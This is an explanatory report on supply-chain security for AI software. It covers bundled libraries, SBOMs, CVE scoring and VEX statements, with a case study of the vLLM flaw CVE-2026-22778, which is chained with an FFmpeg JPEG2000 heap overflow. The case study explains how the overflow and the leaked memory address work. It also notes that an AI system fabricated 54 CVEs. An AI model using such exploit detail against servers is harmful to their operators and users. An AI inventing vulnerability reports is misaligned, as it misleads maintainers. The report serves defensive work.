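# Supply-chain vulnerabilities in AI software and model-hosting infrastructure

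## What an AI system is built from, and how flaws in it are reported

The supply chain of an AI system is everything that goes into it from outside: software packages, model weights, the data used to train them, and the registries and machines used to build and distribute these parts. A company that runs a language model has usually written only a small part of the code involved. The rest comes from volunteers, chip makers, universities and other companies, and a flaw in any of it can make the finished product vulnerable. Ordinary software has the same problem, and most of the processes for reporting and fixing flaws in AI systems were first developed for it.

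### The parts behind one request

A company might download an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone may copy, and offer it to customers as a chat service. A customer's question first reaches a gateway, perhaps the open-source program Envoy, whose routing rules determine which version of the model will answer. It then goes to the serving engine, which loads the weights and runs the model for many users at once. A common choice is vLLM, an open-source Python package that began at the University of California, Berkeley. The company installs vLLM from PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, along with the packages it needs, such as PyTorch, which does the numerical work and was originally developed by Meta. Python is slow at arithmetic and at decoding images or sound, so these packages pass such work to compiled libraries, which are machine code built from C, C++ or Rust,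 often by people with no connection to the package's developers.

Before the model can run, a tokenizer turns the customer's text into numbers. The tokenizer and the weights both come from the model's developer (Meta, for Llama 3), usually through a model hub such as Hugging Face. They have to match, since a tokenizer with a different vocabulary would give the model the wrong numbers. The developer also supplies configuration files that describe the model's structure, and the company adds its own, which contain prompt templates and settings for how the model picks words. The model's arithmetic runs on a graphics processor (GPU), using NVIDIA's driver and CUDA libraries if the chip is made by NVIDIA.

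Nearly everything except the driver sits inside a container image, an archive that packs a program together with the operating-system files it needs. Companies usually start from a base image, often one that NVIDIA publishes, and add layers. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that no single document lists what the finished image contains. It adds that a new GPU driver, or a serving engine's choice of GPU routines, can change a model's numerical results while the weights stay the same.

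Cesarano and Monperrus separate the parts of an AI system into symbolic and trained artifacts. Training scripts, container images, prompt templates and serving configurations are symbolic because people or programs wrote out their logic. An engineer can read them, compare versions or rebuild them from source, though few people read compiled code in practice. Trained artifacts include weights and the fine-tuned, merged or compressed models that developers derive from them. A checksum can confirm that a file of weights is the one the developer published, but the numbers in the file do not show how the model will behave. Repeating the training to check the developer's account of it produces different numbers, because GPU scheduling and rounding vary from run to run. Cesarano and Monperrus identify four resulting gaps, in verification, versioning, observability and traceability, that have no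 direct counterpart in ordinary software.

### Dependencies on the list and off it

A dependency is software that another program needs to run. It is direct if the program's own developers list it, and transitive (or nested) if another dependency brings it in, at any depth. An operator who installs vLLM also gets PyTorch, because vLLM depends on it. PyTorch depends on the templating library Jinja2, which depends on MarkupSafe, a small package for handling text in web pages. The operator didn't choose MarkupSafe, but the installer found it by following published dependency lists. A scanner can follow the same lists and check each package's name and version against a database of known flaws.

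This stops working where one project copies another's code into its own package, a practice called bundling. Python's "wheel" package format makes bundling hard to avoid for compiled code. A wheel is essentially a zip archive that the installer unpacks without compiling anything, so developers have to compile the code in advance, and tools such as auditwheel then copy in the libraries it needs. Larson (2025) explains in *PEP 770*, a proposal to change the Python packaging standard, that the format offered no way to record which libraries were bundled. His example is the wheel for Pillow, a popular Python image-processing package, which contains 16 bundled libraries. Two common scanners, Syft and Grype, detected none of them.

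One of the 16 is libwebp, which decodes images in the WebP format. It had a flaw, CVE-2023-4863, that attackers were already exploiting and could reach through Pillow. *Unmasking Phantom Dependencies with Software Bill-of-Materials as Ecosystem-Neutral Metadata* (Larson, 2025) notes that people who did not know Pillow contained libwebp might not have known to upgrade Pillow. Larson found that 212 of the 5,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI contained libraries copied in by auditwheel. This is a lower bound on the number of packages with bundled libraries, because he searched for the folder name that auditwheel leaves behind, and other tools leave different traces. Scientific computing and AI packages are among the most exposed because they rely heavily on compiled code.

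The usual remedy is a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a product, which *Hidden Dependencies and Component Variants in SBOM-Based Software Composition Analysis* (2026) likens to a list of ingredients. But most SBOMs come from tools that read package lists after the build, so they miss whatever the lists omit. Earlier research found that the lists also include too much, because programs often declare components whose code they never call. PEP 770, which Python's maintainers accepted in April 2025, addresses the omissions by reserving a folder inside each package for an SBOM of its bundled parts. When Larson rebuilt Pillow with one, the scanner found the libraries. Later that year, in *PEP 770 was accepted in April, what's happened since?*, Larson reported that he had counted over 300 projects shipping such data and that auditwheel had adopted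 the standard.

Container images also contain files that no package list accounts for. Reddypalle, Roellke and Torres-Arias (2026), in *Software Dark Matter*, looked for such files in the Debian- and Ubuntu-based images among the 5,000 most downloaded on Docker Hub. Every image had some, and in the median image they made up 21% of files. Most of them are harmless or never run. When the researchers kept only those that a program in the image could reach, or that looked like keys or passwords, about 1% of files remained. But the method treats anything inside a standard Python package folder as accounted for, so libraries bundled there, such as a copy of libwebp inside Pillow, are additional to the 21%.

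### The size of the stack

Cesarano and Monperrus measured how much software an AI stack contains. Their reference stack consists of 48 open-source projects, which declare 4,664 direct dependencies. Tracing those dependencies all the way down gives 11,508 packages. The code totals about 392 million lines. The 48 projects that an operator chooses contain 82.6 million of them, and the dependencies contain 309 million, nearly four times as many.

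To choose the 48 projects, the two researchers started from the jobs that an AI system needs done, such as storing vectors for search, scheduling training runs or keeping a registry of models. They had a language model propose candidates for each job. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as an AI laboratory's engineering blog or a systems paper, documented its use in production, and they ensured that every job had at least one project. This is a reasonable way to build a typical stack, but another team could pick a different 48 and get different totals.

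Hardly any single deployment will match these figures, because the stack covers data collection and training as well as serving. The company in the example above only serves a model that somebody else trained, so it doesn't need much of the stack. The count is also too low in places. For C and C++ projects, the researchers recorded only direct dependencies. They left out links that exist only at run time, such as a program's reliance on a GPU driver. Their line count excludes copies of other people's code inside a project, so the figures largely omit the bundled libraries that scanners also tend to miss. The count covers only software, so it excludes weights and datasets.

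### From discovery to repair

Researchers have long found flaws by reading code and by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large amounts of malformed input until it crashes. In 2026 they also began using AI tools on a large scale. Mozilla's engineers connected Anthropic's models to their existing fuzzing setup and fixed 271 bugs for a single Firefox release, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

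The finder then reports the flaw to the maintainers. In coordinated disclosure, the report is private and both sides withhold the details until a fix is ready. Reddypalle and colleagues did this when they searched container images and found a flaw in one published by Jenkins, a widely used system for building software. The image, meant for Jenkins build machines, contained ready-made cryptographic keys. Every container started from it therefore had the same keys, and an attacker could have posed as a legitimate build machine. The Jenkins security team fixed the image and published an advisory.

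Developers often raise a security problem in a project's public threads well before it enters any vulnerability database, a step that can take up to 392 days, according to *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026). The researchers collected 2.2 million discussions from AI projects on Hugging Face and GitHub and used a trained classifier to identify 312,868 of them as security-related. That total is rough because they tested the classifier on only 100 hand-labelled posts.

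A CVE is a public identifier for one known vulnerability, with a short record of what it affects. Any CVE Numbering Authority can issue one, and there were 502 of these authorities at the end of March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). The non-profit MITRE runs the programme and the US cybersecurity agency CISA funds it. Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for the year by mid-November 2026, compared with 48,150 in the whole of 2025 by another tally. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the rise to AI-assisted search. This is more his judgement than a count, since his company could credit AI tools with only 1,061 flaws in the first half of the year, according to NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026).

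A CVE can describe a flaw that does not exist. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company JFrog examined 55 CVEs from one GitHub repository and concluded that an AI system had made up 54 of them. One had nevertheless received the highest possible severity score.

That score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. An analyst rates how an attacker would reach the flaw (over the network or only from the machine itself, with or without an account) and how much damage would follow, and a formula turns these ratings into a number. The two Jenkins CVEs each scored 9.1. Versions 3.1 and 4.0 use different formulas, so their scores are not directly comparable. The base score, which advisories usually quote, measures severity but not how likely an attack is or whether a given product ever runs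 the faulty code.

Until April 2026, the US standards agency NIST scored every CVE itself in its National Vulnerability Database. It then stopped doing so routinely, which NIST (2026) attributed to a 263% rise in submissions between 2020 and 2025. Users now mostly rely on the score from the organisation that issued the CVE, which may be the maker of the faulty product. NIST also adds details, such as which products a flaw affects, only for priority cases: flaws that attackers already exploit, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in "critical software". Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026) lists categories of critical software that include operating systems, browsers and container environments, but not model servers or machine-learning frameworks. A flaw in one of those must therefore meet another criterion to get priority.

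Meanwhile, the maintainers of the faulty component write a fix and release a new version. Engineers call this fixing it upstream, and for a nested library, more steps must follow. After libwebp's maintainers repaired their decoder, Pillow's maintainers had to build new wheels containing the repaired copy. The maintainers of any project that required an older version of Pillow had to relax that requirement. Then someone had to rebuild each container image, and each operator had to deploy the new image. Different people are responsible for each stage, and any of them can delay the fix.

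Attackers can study the fix as soon as it is public. VulnCheck put the median time from a flaw's publication to its first exploitation at 120 days in 2025 and 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026).

### Compromises, and the five responses to a flaw

A vulnerability is an unintended weakness that an attacker can use, while a compromise means that an attacker has altered the component itself. A vulnerability can lead to a compromise. Attackers exploited one at Ultralytics, a maker of image-recognition software, to publish versions of its Python package that secretly mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. Nguyen and colleagues describe how developers noticed that the package on PyPI did not match the source code, then used a GitHub thread to work out what had happened. Updating to the newest version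 is normally the safe response to a vulnerability, but after a compromise the newest version may be the dangerous one, and anyone who installed it has to assume that an intruder has been on the machine.

A team that learns of a vulnerability in one of its components has five possible responses. It can patch the component by moving to a fixed version. It can remove the component, if the product works without it or with a substitute. It can mitigate the flaw, leaving it in place but making it harder to reach, for example by switching off the feature that contains it. It can document and accept the flaw, in which case a named party records the decision to leave it in place and may publish a VEX statement, a machine-readable notice of whether a known flaw affects a product. Finally, it can dispute that the flaw exists.

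Teams often combine these, for example by mitigating a flaw first and removing the affected product later. Copeland stopped issuing fixes in March 2026 for a refrigeration controller that many supermarkets use, and attackers are exploiting two of the controller's flaws. Clubic advises shops to take the device off the public internet now and plan to replace it.

Most organisations cannot patch everything at once with 100,000 new CVEs a year, and attackers use only about 1.4% of them by VulnCheck's count. CISA dropped its fixed patching deadlines in June 2026. It now wants organisations to deal first with flaws that attackers are exploiting and with internet-facing machines, so other known flaws will stay open for longer.

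Disputes are either about fact, as with the 54 invented CVEs, or about design, where the maintainers agree that their software does what the report describes but say that it is supposed to.

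## A video decoder inside a model server: the vLLM flaw of 2026

On 2 February 2026, the developers of vLLM disclosed that an attacker could take over a server running their software by sending it a link to a video. The flaw, CVE-2026-22778, is present in 18 releases, from 0.8.3 to 0.14.0. It combines a small mistake in vLLM with a serious one in FFmpeg, a set of open-source libraries for decoding sound and video. FFmpeg's maintainers had fixed their part more than five months earlier, but the fix had to go through a third project, OpenCV, to reach vLLM's users, and it was probably delayed there.

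### From a link to the decoder

Some of the models that vLLM serves accept video as well as text. A customer's request can include a link to a video, which vLLM downloads and passes to OpenCV, an open-source computer vision library, to extract the frames. OpenCV uses FFmpeg to decode the video, and OpenCV's Python package includes a compiled copy of FFmpeg. That copy is version 5.1, according to the vLLM developers' advisory. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, contains the advisory's full text. The memory error is in the part of FFmpeg that decodes video frames stored in JPEG2000, an image format common in digital cinema.

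FFmpeg is bundled here, like the libwebp inside Pillow, so a scanner that relies on package lists misses it. An operator who read about the decoder flaw when it became public in September 2025 would have had little reason to connect it with a language-model server.

By default, vLLM accepts requests from anyone who can reach it over the network. Operators can require an API key, a secret string that a customer's program sends with each request, but this did not stop the attack because one of the two entry points that accept video ran the vulnerable code before checking the key. Servers whose model takes no video are safe from the attack, and their operators can formally record them as not affected.

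### 9,600 bytes in a 2,400-byte buffer

Video software usually stores brightness separately from colour. In the layout that matters here, the brightness channel (Y) has one byte for every pixel. People notice fine detail less in colour, so the two colour channels (U and V) have half the width and half the height, and each takes up a quarter of the space. A JPEG2000 file can contain a channel definition, a short field that assigns each stored channel its role.

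FFmpeg's decoder used this field at one stage and ignored it at another. It chose the size of its memory buffers from the order of the channels in the file, but it followed the channel definition when it wrote the pixels. If a file swapped the roles of Y and U, the decoder wrote the full-size brightness channel into a buffer meant for colour. For a frame of width W and height H, the excess in bytes is

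W × H − (W/2 × H/2) = ¾ × W × H

The advisory gives the example of a frame of 150 × 64 pixels. The brightness channel takes up 9,600 bytes, but the buffer holds only 75 × 32 = 2,400, so the other 7,200 bytes are written into adjacent memory. This heap buffer overflow can crash the server. Because the attacker chooses the file's contents, they also have some control over what is written there, and with enough control they can make the program run commands.

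To do that reliably, the attacker needs to know where the program's code is in memory. Operating systems make this hard by placing code and data at random addresses each time a program starts, a defence known as address space layout randomisation. vLLM weakened this defence by mistake. When someone sent it a file that was not a valid image, Pillow produced an error message that included the memory address of the object holding the file, and vLLM returned the message to the sender. According to the advisory, this address cuts the number of guesses an attacker needs from about 4 billion to about eight. The address is useful only to an attacker who also has a second flaw to exploit, and one was available on the same server.

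The advisory is less reliable on which library contains the overflow. It calls the JPEG2000 decoder "libopenjp2" and lists that library among the affected components, but libopenjp2 belongs to OpenJPEG, a separate project. The repair, which FFmpeg developer Michael Niedermayer posted as *fix j2k cdef out of array* (2025), changes only `jpeg2000dec.c`, a file in FFmpeg's own decoder. With the repair, the decoder takes the channel definition into account when it chooses the frame's layout, and rejects files that do not define the expected set of channels. An operator who followed the advisory's component list and updated OpenJPEG would still have the flaw.

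### How long the fix took

Andy Nguyen, a researcher at Google, found the overflow. Niedermayer posted the fix on 6 August 2025, and the log entry *branch release/5.1 updated. ec95928189 avcodec/exr* (Niedermayer, 2025) shows that it was in FFmpeg's 5.1 series eight days later. On 23 August, FFmpeg (2025) announced its next major version, 8.0, which also contains the fix. The flaw became public on 9 September as CVE-2025-9951. Up to this point, coordinated disclosure had worked as intended, because users could install a fixed version before attackers had a description of the problem.

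OpenCV then released version 4.13.0.90 of its Python package. OpenCV's *Releases* dates it to 15 January 2026, while piwheels' *opencv-python*, a page on a site that builds Python packages for the Raspberry Pi, gives 18 January. vLLM's advisory followed on 2 February and named vLLM 0.14.1 as the first safe release.

| Date | Event | Days since the fix in FFmpeg 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August 2025 | FFmpeg's maintainers add the fix to the 5.1 series | 0 |
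| 23 August 2025 | FFmpeg 8.0 comes out with the fix | 9 |
| 9 September 2025 | CVE-2025-9951 makes the decoder flaw public | 26 |
| 18 January 2026 | OpenCV 4.13.0.90 comes out for Python | 157 |
| 2 February 2026 | vLLM's advisory names 0.14.1 as the fixed release | 172 |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenCV 4.13.0.92 comes out for Python | 175 |
| 29 June 2026 | Python's advisory database adds the vLLM flaw | 319 |

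The most dangerous part of the delay was the 146 days between the decoder's CVE and vLLM's advisory. During that time anyone could read about the overflow and study the fix, but vLLM's users had no warning that it affected them. The gap was longer than VulnCheck's 120-day median for first exploitation in 2025. Attackers do not seem to have exploited the vLLM flaw in that time, since CISA recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw on 3 February.

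Some operators may have waited longer for a warning, depending on which database their vulnerability scanner used. The entry in Python's advisory database came 147 days after vLLM's own advisory, while GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), in a different database, is dated 2 February.

### Why the same overflow scored 7.2 and 9.8

The vLLM flaw scores 9.8 out of 10 (critical) under version 3.1 of CVSS. The decoder flaw scores 6.5 (medium) under the same version, according to *CVE-2025-9951* (2025), a page from Tenable, which makes vulnerability scanners. The decoder flaw also has a score of 7.2, but that score uses version 4.0 and is not comparable with the vLLM flaw's 9.8.

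Both version 3.1 scores describe an attack that comes over the network, is easy to carry out, and requires no account or user action. They differ only in the ratings for damage. The decoder's score includes no impact on confidentiality and a low impact on integrity and availability, whereas vLLM's includes a high impact on all three. Some of this difference comes from context, since an analyst scoring a library has to imagine the programs that use it, while an analyst scoring vLLM can see that a successful attacker gets control of a server.

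However, some of the three-point difference between the two advisories is disagreement between analysts. The decoder's CVE already described remote code execution as possible, which is hard to reconcile with a low impact rating. The CVE's version 4.0 rating also contradicts its version 3.1 rating on whether the attacker needs an account and on how difficult the attack is, with version 4.0 rating the difficulty as high.

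CISA assesses flaws in another way, by answering a few questions about urgency, including whether an attacker could automate the attack. For the decoder, CISA answered no on 10 September 2025, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025), a copy of the record kept by Luxembourg's incident-response centre. For vLLM, it answered yes on 3 February 2026, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026). The records give no reasons, but the answers probably differ because an attacker who targets a video player has to persuade somebody to open a file, while a vLLM server downloads whatever link a request contains, and a script can send that request to thousands of servers.

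CISA's exploitation rating, however, is higher for the decoder flaw. The decoder's entry records that a proof of concept, a working demonstration of the flaw, already existed, while vLLM's entry lists "none". Tenable's page puts the decoder flaw's chance of being exploited within 30 days at 0.27%, based on a statistical forecast called EPSS. A team that deals first with critical scores or automatable attacks would have had good reason to put the decoder flaw aside in September, and would then have found the same flaw near the top of its list in February.

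### What the upgrade repaired

vLLM 0.14.1 fixes the leaked address. MITRE's record describes CVE-2026-22778 as the leak, which an attacker can chain with the overflow, and gives 0.14.1 as the release that repairs it. Whether an upgraded server also has a repaired decoder depends on the copy of FFmpeg in its OpenCV package. In a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code, vLLM's developers stated that OpenCV 4.13 contains the fix.

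But a user who listed the files in a 4.13.0.92 wheel reported in a GitHub issue that its FFmpeg libraries had the numbering of the 5.1 series, although OpenCV's build instructions called for 8.0.1. The user gave the version as 5.1.6 and listed 14 CVEs that scanners flag in it. OpenCV's developers compile their wheels inside prebuilt container images, and the user suspected that the build system had kept using old images after the instructions changed. OpenCV's description of 4.13.0.92 mentions a fix to a display dependency but doesn't mention FFmpeg.

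A version number in the 5.1 series does not prove that the decoder is vulnerable, because maintainers often backport a security fix, applying it to an older version without the other changes made since. Niedermayer backported this fix on 14 August, and his log entry for the 5.1 series records the commit as a copy of one from FFmpeg's main line of development. Whether the decoder is vulnerable therefore depends on which 5.1 release OpenCV used. A copy of FFmpeg's changelog in the source code of Fuchsia, a Google operating system, lists the fix under 5.1.7 and not under 5.1.6.

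So the 4.13.0.92 wheels probably still contain the overflow. The evidence for FFmpeg 5.1.6 is the user's report and an OpenCV build file from June 2025, also on GitHub, which specifies that version. The file names in the wheel would also fit 5.1.7, but stale images from before August 2025 would predate the fix. To be certain, an operator has to check the release number inside the compiled library, because "OpenCV 4.13" and "FFmpeg 5.1" are not precise enough.

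Upgrading vLLM was worthwhile even if the overflow is still there. Without the leaked address, an attacker is back to about 4 billion guesses, and many wrong guesses would crash the server and draw attention. Some attackers may only want to crash the server, though, and the upgrade doesn't prevent that. It would also stop protecting against worse attacks if somebody found another way to learn an address. OpenCV has since published wheel 5.0.0.93, and again you can't tell from its version number which FFmpeg version it contains.

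OpenCV could have delivered the fix much more simply. The June 2025 build file used FFmpeg 5.1.6, one release before the repaired version. Changing 5.1.6 to 5.1.7 and rebuilding the images would have given OpenCV's users the fix without moving to a new major version of FFmpeg.

OSV's entry for the vLLM flaw lists only vLLM as an affected package. Other programs also use OpenCV to read videos from strangers, and a scanner that relies on this entry will not warn the people who run them. OSV's earlier advisory *PYSEC-2023-184* (2023) does better by covering OpenCV's wheels themselves, which at the time contained the faulty libwebp. It lists 4.8.1.78 as the first OpenCV release with a repaired copy, so a scanner can find the problem in any program that installs an older release.

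### Backports that the databases missed

Linux distributors also had to deal with the decoder flaw, because most distributions include FFmpeg. Chainguard, which sells container images with few known flaws, had a repaired package by 13 September 2025, four days after the CVE, according to Snyk's *CVE-2025-9951 Affecting ffmpeg-7 package* (2025). Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) shows a fix for Ubuntu 24.04 and a security notice dated 21 October. It marks 22.04, 20.04 and 18.04 as "Ignored", with the explanation "backport too intrusive". OSV's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) lists related SUSE and openSUSE updates, all from 2026.

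Niedermayer fixed the flaw in two small commits, the second of which contains the actual correction and adds 11 lines. Even a fix this short can be hard to move to an older FFmpeg, where the surrounding decoder may work differently. The maintainer then has to bring over other changes first, and each of these can break something for users who chose an old release for its stability. Ubuntu's decision is a form of risk acceptance that leaves users of those three releases with a known flaw and no date for its repair. Red Hat offered no mitigation that met its own criteria, so its customers could not count on an approved workaround while they waited for a patch.

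Two other distributors apparently did not notice that the fix had reached FFmpeg 5.1. Debian's *CVE-2025-9951* rates the flaw as minor and marks version 5.1.7 as vulnerable, with a note to wait for a fix in the 5.1 branch, which already had one. Red Hat's bug tracker has one report on the flaw for Fedora, a Linux distribution that Red Hat sponsors, and another for EPEL, a collection of extra packages for Red Hat's commercial system. In the EPEL report, *CVE-2025-9951 ffmpeg* (Suckevicz, 2025), the packager Dominik Mierzejewski wrote in May 2026 that 5.1 still seemed to be affected and that nobody had backported the fixes. A day earlier, in Suckevicz's Fedora report, Mierzejewski had identified the original repair by the same commit number that Niedermayer's log gives as the source of the 5.1 backport.

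This was an easy mistake to make. A backported commit gets a new number, so searching the 5.1 series for the original number finds it only if the search includes the text of log messages. The fix is listed in FFmpeg's changelog as "implement cdef remapping during pixel format matching", which doesn't sound like a security fix. The entry doesn't mention CVE-2025-9951 because it predates the CVE by 26 days.

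The mistake has practical consequences. If the EPEL package is older than 5.1.7, a minor update could fix the flaw, but its maintainers believe no such update exists. Debian's users may get warnings about a package that is already safe. The CVE record also lists every FFmpeg version before 8.0 as affected. A scanner that relied on that range would falsely flag FFmpeg 5.1.7 and 7.1.2, Chainguard's repaired 7.1.1 and Ubuntu's repaired 6.1.1, but it would miss the FFmpeg inside OpenCV's wheels.

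### Removing the decoder, and what the upgrade broke

Unstructured, a company whose software turns documents into text for language models, removed FFmpeg because its programs use OpenCV on images of pages and don't need video. In a change titled *replace PyPI opencv wheels with ffmpeg-free builds in Dockerfiles*, Unstructured describes compiling OpenCV from source without FFmpeg and using that build in its container images instead of the PyPI wheels. This eliminated all 14 CVEs. The developers then ran a text-recognition model on a real document to check that everything still worked.

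Unstructured now has to build OpenCV itself and repeat the work whenever OpenCV's developers fix something else. A company that runs a video model on vLLM can't copy the approach directly, because vLLM's default method of reading video depends on the part that Unstructured removed. It could instead build OpenCV with a repaired FFmpeg, but the FFmpeg version has to be compatible with OpenCV's code. FFmpeg 9, for example, no longer has a data field that OpenCV 4.13.0 reads, and the two would not compile together without the patch submitted in Locash (2026).

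The upgrade that vLLM's developers chose broke vLLM on servers set to require cryptographic software certified under the Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS). US government agencies, and many companies that work for them, must use such software. The June 2025 build file for the video library OpenCV also specifies a version of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. A private copy of OpenSSL inside a wheel could clash with the certified copy on the server, and this is a plausible cause of the failure.

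Operators of these servers could postpone the whole upgrade, which would leave the memory address leak unfixed, or install vLLM 0.14.1 and force it to run with an older OpenCV. If the 4.13 wheels do contain FFmpeg 5.1.6, using an older OpenCV would not have reduced their protection against the overflow.

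## When a written record is accepted in place of a patch

Operators who leave a known flaw in place usually have to write down why. Some claim that nobody can exploit the flaw in their product, for example because the product never runs the faulty code. Others concede that an attacker could exploit it but accept the risk, perhaps because no patch exists or the patch would break something they need. Testing can disprove the first claim, but accepting a risk is a judgement about trade-offs. Regulators treat the two differently, and new rules on both began to apply in the European Union and the United States in the second half of 2026.

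### Four statuses and five reasons

VEX is a common format for claims that a flaw does no harm in a particular product. A working group of software makers, security companies and public agencies started on it in 2020, and CISA later coordinated the work. Under CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023), a VEX statement gives one status for one vulnerability in one or more products. A scanner can generate the text, but the author must be a person or organisation and is responsible for the content. The author also adds a version number and the dates of the first issue and the last change.

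There are four statuses. "Not affected" means the flaw does no harm in this product and requires no action. "Affected" means the flaw can do harm, and the author has to add an action statement, which should explain how to repair the flaw or reduce the risk. "Fixed" means the product contains a repair. "Under investigation" means the author has not decided yet, and CISA expects this status to change when the investigation ends. If there is no statement about a flaw in a product, readers cannot assume the product is safe.

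A flaw that an operator has decided to accept still has the status "affected", because none of the four statuses means "accepted". The decision belongs in the action statement or in a separate record. An operator who marks such a flaw "not affected" to clear it from a list makes a false claim about the product.

Authors who choose "not affected" must give a reason, either in their own words or by picking one of five standard justifications. The examples here come from CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022).

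| Justification | What the author claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Component not present | The product does not contain the faulty component | Scanners expect the program sudo in a container image, but the developers removed it |
| Vulnerable code not present | The product contains the component without its faulty part | The compiler left out the faulty function |
| Vulnerable code not in execute path | The product contains the faulty code but never runs it | A program uses OpenSSL only for random numbers, so the Heartbleed flaw elsewhere in OpenSSL does no harm |
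| Vulnerable code cannot be controlled by adversary | The product runs the code, but an attacker cannot influence it | A logging function runs only when hardware fails |
| Inline mitigations already exist | An attacker can influence the code, but a built-in protection blocks the attack | A device's own firewall closes the port, and the user cannot open it |

Some of these claims are much easier to check than others. Anyone who has the container image can list its files and confirm that a component is missing. To confirm that a product never runs a piece of code, they would have to consider everything the program might do, and CISA warns that an attacker may be able to divert it down an unexpected path. Inline mitigations count only if neither an attacker nor the user can switch the protection off. An operator who disables video in a configuration file can't use that justification, because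 the next administrator could enable it again.

Issuers also define the terms slightly differently. Docker, which makes container software, publishes statements about its own hardened images. In Docker's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)*, "affected" means the company has confirmed that the flaw is exploitable and has no fix yet, which is narrower than CISA's definition. Alrich (2023), a member of the working group, complained that VEX had little documentation and that CISA's papers contradicted each other.

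### The same decoder on two servers

Suppose that a company runs vLLM 0.14.0 on two servers, one for a text-only model and one for a model that also takes video. Both servers use the same container image, so both contain the OpenCV package with the faulty FFmpeg decoder. According to the vLLM developers' advisory, which OSV reproduces, deployments that do not serve a video model are not affected. On 3 February 2026, the day after the advisory, the company could have issued these two statements:

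| Field | Text-only server | Video server |
|---|---|---|
| Product | vLLM 0.14.0 in the company's chat image, with a named text-only model and configuration | vLLM 0.14.0 in the same image, with a named video model and configuration |
| Vulnerability | CVE-2026-22778 | CVE-2026-22778 |
| Status | Not affected | Affected |
| Reason or action | Vulnerable code not in execute path: the model takes no video, so vLLM never calls the decoder | Block requests that contain video. Upgrade to vLLM 0.14.1 and check which FFmpeg release its OpenCV package contains |
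| Author | The company's security team | The company's security team |
| First issued | 3 February 2026 | 3 February 2026 |

The statement for the text-only server becomes false as soon as someone replaces its model with one that accepts video. An administrator can do this by changing a start-up setting, without modifying vLLM, OpenCV or any other package. If the server loads its weights from outside the image, the image's checksum stays the same, so a scanner that matches VEX statements to images by checksum would keep suppressing the warning after the server had become vulnerable.

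For this reason the example names the model and the configuration as part of the product. CISA lets authors define a product as they like, but with this definition the company needs a new statement for each combination of model and settings. A second program in the same container could also make the statement false if it used OpenCV to open videos from strangers.

After the upgrade, the company can change the video server's status for CVE-2026-22778 to "fixed". The decoder flaw has its own identifier, CVE-2025-9951, and needs its own statement. Since the newer OpenCV package probably still contains FFmpeg 5.1.6, the accurate status for that flaw is "under investigation" until somebody checks the compiled library. A customer who read only the "fixed" statement would probably think the whole problem was fixed.

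A server whose model accepts images but not video is harder to classify. According to the advisory, it is not affected, because an attacker cannot reach the decoder. But a broken image could still make the server leak a memory address, and MITRE's record describes CVE-2026-22778 as that leak. Two careful analysts could therefore give this server different statuses for the same CVE.

### Who may issue a statement

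Almost anyone may issue a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement. CISA's *When to Issue VEX Information* (2023) lists suppliers (including open-source maintainers and Linux distributions), researchers, coordinators, makers of scanning tools, auditors, regulators and experienced users. CISA considers it reasonable to treat a supplier as the authority on its own products, but leaves that decision to the reader. It recommends that issuers sign their statements digitally. A signature shows who issued a statement and that nobody has changed it since, but the statement can still be wrong.

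Suppliers usually know their code best, but they also benefit from declaring a product "not affected", which saves them from writing a patch and, as CISA points out, reduces calls to their support staff. An outside researcher has less reason to downplay a flaw but may not have the source code. VEX has no rule for deciding between a supplier and a researcher who disagree.

CISA warns readers not to assume that a component's status also applies to a product that contains it. A customer can usually rely on a supplier's statement that a component is absent, unless the customer's own engineers have added it back. A statement about which code runs is less likely to hold for every customer, because it depends on how each one uses the software. OpenCV's developers cannot know whether a given user opens videos from strangers, and vLLM's developers cannot know which model an operator will load. Only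 the operator had all the facts needed for a statement about the FFmpeg decoder, but had probably never heard of the decoder. CISA also acknowledges that many open-source projects lack the resources to write VEX statements.

### How many flaws an attacker can reach

Security specialists widely believe that most flaws in components do no harm in the finished product. Alrich put the share at over 90%, based on broad agreement among specialists rather than a study. The strongest evidence comes from Java. In *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation in the Maven Ecosystem*, Mir, Keshani and Proksch (2023) examined about 3 million packages from Maven, the main Java registry. They collected each package's transitive dependencies, built a call graph (a map of which functions call which others) and searched it for a path to vulnerable code. About a third of the packages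 counted as vulnerable only because of transitive dependencies, but fewer than 1% of all packages had a path to the vulnerable code.

This result supports the specialists' view but does not confirm their figure. The researchers counted packages, while an operator needs to know about individual flaws in a running system. A call-graph path to a flaw does not prove that an attacker can exploit it, and a missing path proves little if the graph is incomplete.

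Call graphs for Python can have large gaps, because a Python program often chooses which function to call only while it is running. Salis and colleagues (2021) compared the output of their tool PyCG with call graphs they worked out by hand. About 99% of the calls PyCG reported were real, but it found only about 70% of the calls that existed. A path to a flaw may consist of many calls, and a tool that misses one can miss the whole path.

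Compiled code causes a further problem. In vLLM, for example, Python code calls OpenCV to open a video. OpenCV is compiled, so a tool that reads only Python can't trace the call any further. At runtime, vLLM also selects which installed OpenCV backend reads the video. That backend usually relies on FFmpeg, which selects a decoder based on the file's contents. Whether the JPEG2000 decoder runs therefore depends on the file a customer sends.

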